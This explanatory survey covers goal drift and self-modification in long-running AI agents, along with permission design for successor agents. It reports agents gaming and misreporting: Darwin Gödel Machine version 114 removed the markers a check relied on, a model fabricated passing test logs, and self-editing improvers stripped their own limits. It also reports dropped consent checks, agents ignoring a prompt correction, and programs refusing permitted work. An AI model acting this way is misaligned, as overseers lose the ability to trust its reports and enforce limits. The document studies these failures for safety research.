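The pressure comes from other messages, none of which directly instructs the agent to change its goal. Stakeholders email to complain about the fund's direction, and news articles praise competitors that pursue the opposite goal. Once the agent begins to drift, articles praise it for the change.

Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that serve its goal. The drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without any:

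$$D = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}})$$

An agent that invests 80% of its money in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. With the profit goal, the two stronger models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Drift fell sharply for every model when the prompt also described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and instructed it to ignore the other.

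In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to low emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. It had to notice for itself when the fund reached that size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits, even without any pressure. In 240 runs, some of which began with 64 quarters of pursuing profits, Sonnet never bought stocks that conflicted with the new goal after the switch. Overall, the agents were worse at selling what they already held than at choosing what to buy next.

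### Distance or imitation?

By the time the agent should switch, its instructions are tens of thousands of tokens back, but this distance alone explains little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, drift was much lower in nearly every case. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites a compatible result from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Every model tested there had some runs that broke down, but the breakdowns showed no clear correlation with the context filling up.

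Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents drift by imitating their earlier replies. They kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. An agent that only copied its past replies would produce more nonsense, buy nothing, and get the maximum drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most here too. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result "only suggestive evidence". It also shows only that agents copy the form of earlier replies, not that they adopt the goal behind them.

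A later experiment gives stronger evidence of imitation. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a tool, changed the tool without notice, and gave them a similar task. In one run, an agent scheduled a meeting by listing people under `attendees`. The calendar service then renamed this field `guests`. The tool definition in the agent's context showed the new name, but the agent wrote `attendees` again. The service accepted the request and saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

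When the tool definition showed the change, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 49% of the time. Agents whose earlier task had used the current version always succeeded, although their instructions were about equally far back. Agents with no earlier task succeeded at least 88% of the time. The agents with out-of-date experience failed because they copied an action that had been correct when they first took it.

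### Taking over from a weaker agent

If agents imitate the record in their context, a reliable agent might pick up bad behaviour from another agent's record. Arike and colleagues found signs of this when they swapped the records of their best and worst models. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks when it continued from its own record, but it sometimes did when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's record. Most of the individual differences weren't statistically significant.

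*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven newer model versions, using the same market and a stricter prompt. All seven showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of direct pressure with profit as the goal. The researchers then took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse.

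In two further tests, GPT-4o-mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 16 or 32 quarters, then kept pursuing it for ten quarters after it should have switched to profit. The newer model then took over. The table shows which models consistently returned to the correct goal in each test. "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they act. The last column comes from a separate test in which a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt.

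| Model | Recovered after pressure | Recovered after 16-quarter phase | Recovered after 32-quarter phase | Followed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% of runs |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | 100% of runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | No | More often than the standard version |
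| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | Third most often |

Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all three tests. Giving the system prompt priority over other messages was only weakly linked to resisting drift, so a developer can't use a test of obedience to predict how a model will behave when it inherits a long record. Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it readily adopted another agent's drift. The thinking version of Gemini rarely obeyed the system prompt when it conflicted with the user, but recovered in one of the three tests.

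Many of the models that failed to recover knew what the goal was. After the temporary-goal phases, they typically put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including the money already invested. Their score at quarter $t$ is

$$D_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t}\right)$$

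where $A_t$ is the money in stocks that serve the goal, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $B_t$ is the total. Suppose an agent inherits \$80 million of the wrong stocks and invests \$20 million of new money correctly. It still scores 0.8, although every purchase it made was right. The successor inherits the earlier agent's unfinished business as well as its habits, and has to decide to undo it.

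This may help explain why the models did better in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients first in a queue, while messages urged it to put the sickest first. After taking over a queue from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover fully in the pressure test. Both it and the standard Gemini failed to recover fully after the temporary-goal test. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. The agent can also fix a badly ordered queue in one step, without selling anything.

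In the stock-market pressure test, the researchers ran each model ten times on a single drifting transcript. Another transcript might change the ranking. Small changes to the prompt might too, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly that the budget included existing holdings.

### Texts that models rewrite many times

A long chain can also distort its own record without a bad agent starting it. To study this, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had a model rewrite a text, gave the result to a fresh copy, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Every input repeated the instruction, as in Continuous Context Management, so no copy could lose its task.

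The texts still changed, and they tended to converge on similar properties wherever they started. To measure this, Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the original:

$$y_{\text{final}} = I + s\,y_{\text{initial}}$$

If $s$ is between 0 and 1, repeating the whole chain moves every text towards the value $I/(1-s)$, called the *attractor*. The closer $s$ is to 0, the stronger the pull. With made-up values of $I = 800$ characters and $s = 0.2$, the attractor is 1,000 characters. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,200 after one chain of 50 rewrites and to 1,040 after a second. A text of 500 characters would grow to 900 and then to 980.

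Texts drifted most when the instruction left the most freedom, so "continue" changed them more than "rephrase". The first rewrite was also a poor predictor of later ones. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic at first, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine nearly identical steps.

Recent models still distort text in these chains. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how repeated paraphrasing changes how certain a text sounds. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from chest X-ray reports, 20% sounded more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain hardly grew. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. In a chain of agents, a handoff note that says "possible cause, not checked" could gradually turn into a statement of fact, which later sessions would have no reason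 to check.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured damage to the work itself. They gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging it again. Each edit was made in a new session with only the current documents and the instruction. Averaged across 52 kinds of document, the three best models kept 71.5% to 80.9% of the content after 20 edits.

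GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after the first two edits and 71.5% at the end of the test. It would have ended at about 56% if every later pair of edits had done the same proportional damage, so the loss slowed down, unlike in the theoretical worst case for self-modifying agents, where it grows exponentially. But the loss didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60% when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits. Drops of at least ten points in a single pair of edits accounted for about 80% of the total loss, so an overseer who checked a few edits at random could easily miss the most damaging ones.

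### Notes that bias their own reader

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) is a field report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen AI agents in specialist roles. Each agent starts every session by reading files about its role and recent work. One agent's status file was supposed to list current tasks, but had turned into a record of its mistakes and corrections from about 20 sessions. The person in charge kept noticing that this agent seemed hesitant and defensive, and coaching didn't help.

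According to the report, the file caused the behaviour it recorded. The agent began each session by reading about its failures, worked more tentatively, received another correction, and added that to the file. The agent proposed shortening the file, but it would still have begun each session by reading about its failures. The business instead moved lasting lessons to a separate set of rules and emptied its agents' session files. This didn't always work. One agent's session file shrank to 2 KB, but its status file, which it also read at startup, had grown into a 66 KB journal.

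The report notes that this is one business's interpretation of its own agents, with no controlled comparison. The hesitant agent may have had harder work than the others, which would explain both the corrections and the caution.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) ran a controlled test of a similar effect on 11 recent models. Each model read about an earlier run in which an agent had sensibly chosen the more reliable of two tools, but the tool had failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model chose between the tools, given the lesson and a long log of both tools' results that clearly showed which was better. The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

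In a chain, a wrong lesson can lead an agent to avoid the actions that would correct it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain request always fails, so it never makes the request again and never finds out that it was wrong. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors that only affect later behaviour from errors that the agent also writes into new notes. Deleting the original note isn't enough to remove an error of the second kind, because the new notes can still contain it.

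Better note-writing instructions help. Nakayashiki's models chose the worse tool only 3.1% of the time when the instruction was the same after success and failure and explicitly allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. The usual instruction after a failure is to write a lesson, so the model writes one even when the agent was just unlucky.

### Reported cases, and users who change their minds

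*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 reported AI failures from two public databases and found accumulated drift in 56, or about 8%. In 43 of these, a person was involved at each step. The other 13 involved more autonomous agents. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. It bought a live fish, and customers persuaded it to cut prices to zero and give away stock until the business went broke.

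These figures don't show how common drift is, because the databases contain only failures that someone noticed and reported, and drift is easy to miss when each step looks reasonable. The category also includes cases other than drift from an assigned goal, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which became abusive within 16 hours of its release as it adapted to what users wrote, and ChatGPT addressing people by names they hadn't given it.

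Wang and colleagues define this kind of drift as movement away from an agent's intended role or "from what the user currently wants". Arike and colleagues measure movement away from the original goal. The two definitions conflict when a user changes their mind. If the fund's owner decides in the fourth year that emissions matter more than profit, an agent that keeps chasing profit still follows its original instruction but no longer does what its owner wants.

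Menon and colleagues also had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did. The standard version and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. Imitating the record can therefore make an agent ignore a legitimate correction, including a person's edit to a prompt file between sessions.

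Also, not all the drift in the trading tests was necessarily a mistake. In one email, a pension trustee reports a \$12 million shortfall and demands "performance, not principles". The trustee has no authority to change the fund's goal, but a prompt that only states the goal doesn't make that clear, and a conscientious manager might well take the message seriously. This ambiguity may be why drift fell so much when the prompt ruled out other goals. In the emergency room setting, an agent that treats the sickest patients first counts as drifting, though many people would prefer it to one that checks their insurance.

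To measure drift in a working chain, an overseer needs a protected, dated record of the goal and a list of the people who may change it. The overseer can then compare the agent's behaviour with the latest goal that one of those people approved. If an agent writes in a handoff note that the user now wants something different, the overseer can look for the message where the user said so.

### Do stronger models remove the problem?

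One form of drift has largely disappeared in stronger models. The pressure that swayed all four models Arike tested had almost no effect on those Menon tested a year later. Models have also become much better at preserving documents. In Laban's test, GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

Progress on inherited errors is less even. The newest models Menon tested date from late 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones. In Nakayashiki's test from October 2026, an unlucky lesson had a small or undetectable effect on the three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The lesson clearly misled six other recent models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3. Belem and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using larger models to paraphrase medical text. Claude Opus 4.7 made 17% of the sentences sound more certain,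 only slightly fewer than the much smaller Haiku.

A strong model may also depend on a weaker one for information. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested main agents that had a sub-agent read documents and report back. The main agent accepted a false claim in 11 of 540 runs when both agents used equally capable models, and in 553 of 900 when the sub-agent used a weaker one. The gap was smaller in Claude Code, at 0 and 20 out of 180. As with a cheaper summarizer, the developer has to test the combination of models that will run.

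Imitation can also help the developer. When Xu and colleagues gave agents a hand-written history in which the earlier agent had checked its result, the agents copied the check along with the outdated request. The check removed most of the harm from the tool change.

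## Choosing a successor by test: the Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that can write code can also rewrite its own scaffold. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would adopt such a change only after proving that it was an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system, called the DGM, has a coding agent edit its own program and then scores the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, and any of them can become the parent of a later one.

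Testing is far more practical than proof, but a score reflects only what the test measures. If no test scores a rule, a version can lose the rule without losing any points, as happened in several experiments.

### One generation

The first agent in the archive is a simple Python program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, each generation goes as follows:

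1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring versions that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent treats the request as an ordinary programming task and makes the change to its own code. The result is the child.
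4. The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. The system adds the child to the archive with its score, or discards it if it no longer runs or can't edit code.

For the draw in step 1, let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks a version solves and $n$ the number of its children that can edit code. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

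$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

A version that solves half the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% of the tasks and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be picked. The developers wanted weaker versions to have a chance of being chosen because one of them may contain an idea that leads to better results several edits later.

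The parent writes only its successor's program. The models' weights, the benchmark, o1's diagnosis step and the rule for choosing parents stay the same, and a fixed outer program launches every version. A person could read a successor's code before it runs, but the system doesn't wait for a review. The developers relied on a sandbox, time limits and monitoring.

### What the edits gained

After 80 generations, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The developers also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the exercises. To find out which parts of the design mattered, they removed them one at a time:

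| Set-up | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit made every later edit harder. The best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored below their parents, at generations 4 and 56.

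Strict self-improvement, in which better agents make better edits, accounts for the smaller part of the gain. When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full DGM run. The comparison was also unequal, because the full run took about two weeks and cost an estimated \$22,000, while the runs without self-improvement or without an archive cost about \$10,000 each.

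The edits were the kind a human engineer might make. One let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Others had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best, or keep a record of what had already failed.

The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the first agent had scored 14.2%. Luck probably explains some of the drop from 38% to 30.7%. An agent able to solve half of all such tasks would typically score about 7 points above or below 50% on a sample of 50, and the highest scorer out of dozens tends to be one that was lucky.

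The gains carried over unevenly to new models and tasks. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having evolved on it, and with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same model. But the best Polyglot agent scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini, barely above the first agent's 32.0%. An agent therefore needs to be tested again whenever its program, model or tasks change.

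### Before and after the DGM

A simpler system had already shown that a program could use a language model to improve itself. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a model for better versions, and returns the best one. They then ran the improver on its own code:

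$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds and $L$ is the language model, whose weights don't change. The score $\hat{u}$ measures how good other programs are after the improver has worked on them. There is no archive, so each improver replaces the one before.

With GPT-4, the average score on a difficult pattern-finding problem rose over the first few rounds, but it fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver evolved with GPT-4 also did better than the original on five other kinds of problem, by anywhere from 1.5 to 54 points.

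Zelikman and colleagues first put limits on running time and model calls in the improver's prompt. But the prompt was part of the code the improver was rewriting, and later versions removed the limits. The researchers then moved them into the description of the scoring function, outside that code. A coding agent that can edit `PROMPT.md` creates the same problem, and the solution is again to put the limits where the agent can't edit them.

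Self-editing agents have since become much stronger. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a possible parent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-agent raised a score on SWE-bench from 70.6% to 75.4%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier systems based each edit on a single failed attempt. Their system can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. It raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

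Some newer systems can also edit parts that the DGM kept fixed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes one such system, Hyperagents, in which one agent modifies both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making improvements.

### A perfect score from missing markers

The DGM's developers also tried using it to fix a fault in its agents. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context grew long, it sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it made up a log of six passing tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such a log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

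To detect this, the developers had the agent's program write markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. They ran the DGM for 150 generations, scoring each version on three tasks. A version could earn up to 2 points by avoiding made-up calls and using real tools throughout.

Version 96 scored 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had improved the logging and tried removing made-up tool results from the output. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0, but its model still made up tool results. The latest edit had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them. The model no longer had any markers to copy, so the check did not detect the made-up results.

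The archive records every version's parent and the exact change between them. Only two edits separated version 114 from the first agent, so the developers had little to read, and they could see that the second edit removed the markers. A comment in the new code describes the change as "Use structured format instead of text markers". That sounds like routine tidying, and it's unclear from the record whether the model meant to defeat the check.

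An ancestry record helps locate a fault once someone suspects one. Here, a perfect score after two edits was a good reason to suspect one. A version that removed the markers but scored only moderately might have gone unnoticed.

The developers had hidden the checking code from the agents because this sort of cheating happened more often when agents could read it. Hiding the code didn't protect the markers, which were in the agent's own program. A more secure design would record tool calls in software that the agent can't edit.

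### Auditing the whole ancestry

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) later examined the DGM's main runs more systematically in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They had GPT-5.6 Luna read the changes in the published records of several self-improving systems, including the DGM, and look for edits that raise a measured result without improving the agent, or that break a requirement such as keeping complete and accurate records.

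The auditor flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the DGM's generations and 73.6% of Hyperagents' generations. The DGM's final best agents had inherited an average of 3.5 flagged edits, some of them from the first ten generations.

These rates are uncertain. On test cases with known answers, the auditor caught 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If each harmless edit had a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag a change containing ten of them 48% of the time. But the harmless test edits closely resembled bad ones, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms.

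The DGM's developers had reviewed the changes and reported that the changes focused on improving coding. That may be compatible with the audit, since Wang and colleagues count an incomplete log as tampering even if it doesn't affect the score. Their result suggests that selecting for a high score fails to remove the flagged edits, and every later version can inherit an early one. It doesn't show that these edits produced the DGM's gains.

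### Rules that the tests leave out

Suppose a developer used this method on the complaint sorter and scored each version by how many complaints it sorted correctly. A version that lost "Don't contact anyone" from its prompt would score just as well as before. If it then emailed Dana, got an answer and sorted her complaint correctly, it would score higher, so selection would favour breaking the rule. To prevent this, the developer would have to include unclear complaints like Dana's in the test and deduct points for any email.

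Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who did not develop the DGM, measured this effect in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that perform protected actions, such as making a purchase only with a user's consent. Each history of edits began with a correct program, called the founder. In every generation the model proposed two new versions, and the system normally kept the cheapest one that passed the tests.

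The models in this experiment (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) always received the complete rules and an instruction to preserve them. But for the first three generations, the system ran only half of the tests. These covered basic requests and refusals, for example, but not changes in permission between requests. By the third generation, the programs in the consent task had cut their running costs by 70.6%, and only 15.3% of them were still safe, meaning that they took no unauthorized action in a separate set of hidden tests.

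Consent programs went from safe to unsafe 61 times in these histories, and the new version was cheaper in 60 of those cases. Checking for consent costs money, so a version that skipped a necessary check looked like an improvement. When the system ran all the tests from the start, every history in the consent task ended with a safe program.

Later testing may also fail to remove a bad rule if it omits what the earlier tests omitted. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, in which some training tasks used websites with security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, and its successors wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. They kept doing so after further evolution on a clean benchmark, presumably because its score didn't depend on checking certificates.

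### A shortcut that became unsafe

Complete tests can also go out of date. In the main example from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, the founder asks a service for permission before every protected action. An edited version saves time by storing the answer and asking again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The edited version passes every test, and it is safe at first because any change in permission also changes that number.

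Then the service introduces delegated permission, which lets one person's access depend on another's. If the second person loses access, the first should lose it too, but the version number of the first person's token doesn't change, so the edited program keeps using the old answer. The founder is still correct because it checks every time.

A proof might not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's axioms had included the assumption that the number always changes with the permission, it could have proved the shortcut safe, but that conclusion would have been wrong once the service changed.

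GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest editor, and its programs had passed all the original tests, but 22 of 24 were unsafe after a change of this kind, the most of any editor. Qwen3 Coder's programs all remained correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's tended to refuse permitted work.

Zhang and colleagues then examined how long the unsafe programs would stay in use. They ran 48 histories with GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5, using parts of two existing systems, including the DGM's code for choosing parents and updating the archive. The rules changed after eight generations. When the system ranked programs by their old scores, it was still selecting the same unsafe programs after 100 generations in 22 of the 48 histories. Each of those archives contained a correct alternative. In one history, the system kept choosing the third program, which had an old score of 0.108 and would have scored zero on the new tests,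 even though the archive contained correct programs from generations 9 and 13.

Rescoring the archive with the new tests solved most of this. All 48 selected programs then passed, and in the history just described, the system switched to the program from generation 13 before making another edit. But when the researchers combined events in ways the tests hadn't included, 3 of the 48 programs were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores. A limited set of tests can miss such failures, since a program that breaks a rule in 5% of situations would still pass 24 independent tests 29% of the time.

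Which program the system retests also matters. In a related experiment with 72 histories, retesting only the parents that the model was about to edit left 22 unsafe programs running, while retesting the programs in use left none that failed the new tests.

### Repairing a failed version

Detecting a failure doesn't stop it if the system has no other version to run. Many selection rules keep the current version when all the new ones fail, even if it has failed too. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 unsafe programs to repair. Across both models, there were 14 cases in which the model's first two proposals both failed. In all 14, keeping the current program was unsafe and going back to the founder was safe.

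The system must also decide which version to edit next. The researchers had the three models that produced the 42 unsafe programs try to repair them for six generations, with full test feedback. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the founder.

The likely reason is that the failed version is missing a check, and the model has to work out which one from a few failed tests. In one consent program, the whole repair was to add one comparison between the version number saved with the consent and the current one. The founder already contains every check, so a model editing it only has to avoid removing any.

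This advantage depends on the model. Most of the programs that remained unsafe came from Qwen3 Coder. Devstral 2 repaired all of its programs from either starting point, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with its 42. Sonnet 4.5 left one program unsafe when it edited the failed version and none when it edited the founder. A strong model therefore gains little from starting again from the founder, but its system still needs a safe program to run during the repair.

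Editing the founder didn't prevent failures, but it shortened them. In the longer consent experiment, 63 of 72 histories became unsafe at some point when the models always edited the founder, and 61 did when they edited the latest version. Only 7 histories ended unsafe in the first group, compared with 48 in the second.

Always returning to the founder also discards useful edits. A better compromise was to keep building on the latest version and, if it failed, restore an earlier one that passed the current tests. If none passed, the system paused. All 288 histories run this way, across four kinds of task, ended with a fully correct program, and running costs fell by 43.5% on average. That figure excludes testing costs, which exceeded the savings when each version did only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was about 65% of the founder's. What permissions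 a restored program should have is a separate decision.

These were small programs with exact rules and reliable tests. The researchers also evolved the instructions and memory of customer-service agents, then checked what the agents did after a customer withdrew consent. The agents proposed unauthorized actions in 63 of 672 cases before the edits and in 57 of 672 after six generations of edits, so the edits did not make the agents measurably less safe in that setting.

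## Permission, stopping and responsibility across a chain of successors

When a system restores an earlier version of an agent after a failure, someone has to decide what that version may do. The same is true of new versions that an agent creates when nothing has failed. Suppose the owner of a lamp shop authorizes an agent on Monday to sort complaints and pay refunds of up to \$100 in total. By Friday the agent has rewritten its notes many times, edited its program and split into two copies. The owner has never seen these versions. It is unclear whether they still have permission to pay refunds, and someone has to be responsible if one of them pays the wrong person.

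### Does Monday's permission still apply?

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that a grant of permission should settle three things on the day the user gives it:

- The *ceiling* $B$ is everything the agent may ever do under this grant.
- The *active authority* $P_t$ is the part of the ceiling that the agent can use at time $t$.
- The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the grant survives.

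A monitor that the agent can't modify checks all three before every protected action. If the agent's current task seems to call for the authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$, the monitor allows only the part inside the ceiling:

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

The agent can give up authority at any time. To gain more, it needs evidence of a kind that the grant specifies. Only the user can raise the ceiling on its authority, by issuing a new grant. If the agent changes in a way that the envelope doesn't list, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the next action would be harmless.

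The shop owner's envelope might permit new notes and bug fixes but not a different model. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an old grant stale:

| Kind of change | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Control state | The agent rewrites its notes on who deserves a refund |
| Capability | It gains a tool that can reach the internet |
| Delegation | It hands some complaints to a copy of itself |
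| Task or phase | It moves from drafting refunds to paying them |
| Trust context | A sentence from a customer's email becomes a rule in its notes |
| Enforcement | It becomes able to edit the software that checks refunds |

The move from drafting to paying is easy to miss, because the model, program and tools can all stay the same.

A good track record doesn't justify raising the limit on an agent's permissions, because the agent produces much of that record itself. For example, version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score after removing the markers that the test relied on.

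Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can carry its effects beyond the ceiling if the monitor sees every protected action and never underestimates what an action will do. The proof doesn't show that a refund goes to the right customer. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often grants go stale in practice, or how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

### Changes that are hard to see

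A transition envelope works only if the monitor notices the change. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a long-lived agent into five layers and scores how hard each is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects later behaviour, $r$ is how easily someone can reverse a change, and $o$ is how visible the layer is.

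| Layer | Changes ($\mu$) | Effect ($c$) | Reversible ($r$) | Visible ($o$) | Score ($g$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training in how to behave | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description, such as a character file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights while in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

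Tallam chose the numbers in the table to illustrate an argument and didn't measure them. A character file may change constantly, but anyone can read it and restore the old version. People can read an agent's memory too, but they can't easily tell how an entry will affect its decisions. Since most self-calling agents can't change their weights, memory is the layer to worry about. The scheme has no separate layer for the agent's program, the part that the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites.

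A small experiment tested whether undoing a visible change is enough. Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini a self-description that made it careful, and a judge model rated its decisiveness at 2.0 out of 7. With a description that called for quick, confident answers, the rating was 7.0. The agent then built up memories under the second description. When Tallam restored the first description but left the memories, the rating fell only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained:

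$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0} = 0.68$$

The test used only five tasks. The memories came from a user's requests for fast answers, and one request began "please remember", so some of the remaining shift may be the agent doing what the user wanted. But a shop owner who restores Monday's prompt on Friday doesn't get Monday's agent back unless they also restore the memory.

Tallam recommends separating authorization to act from authorization "to become". Most permission systems cover only what an agent may access. The transition envelope is one way to specify what the agent may become.

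An agent's permissions shouldn't be stored in its own notes. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fed an agent's action log back into its memory for three rounds. The model that wrote the memory created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 when it was given neutral text. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points. The larger effect was on legitimate actions, which fell by 14.3 points.

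### One limit for the whole family

Two Friday copies raise a problem that Zhang and Zhang leave open. If each copy inherits Monday's grant, each can spend \$100. After three rounds of splitting in two, eight copies could spend \$800 in total while each stayed within its limit.

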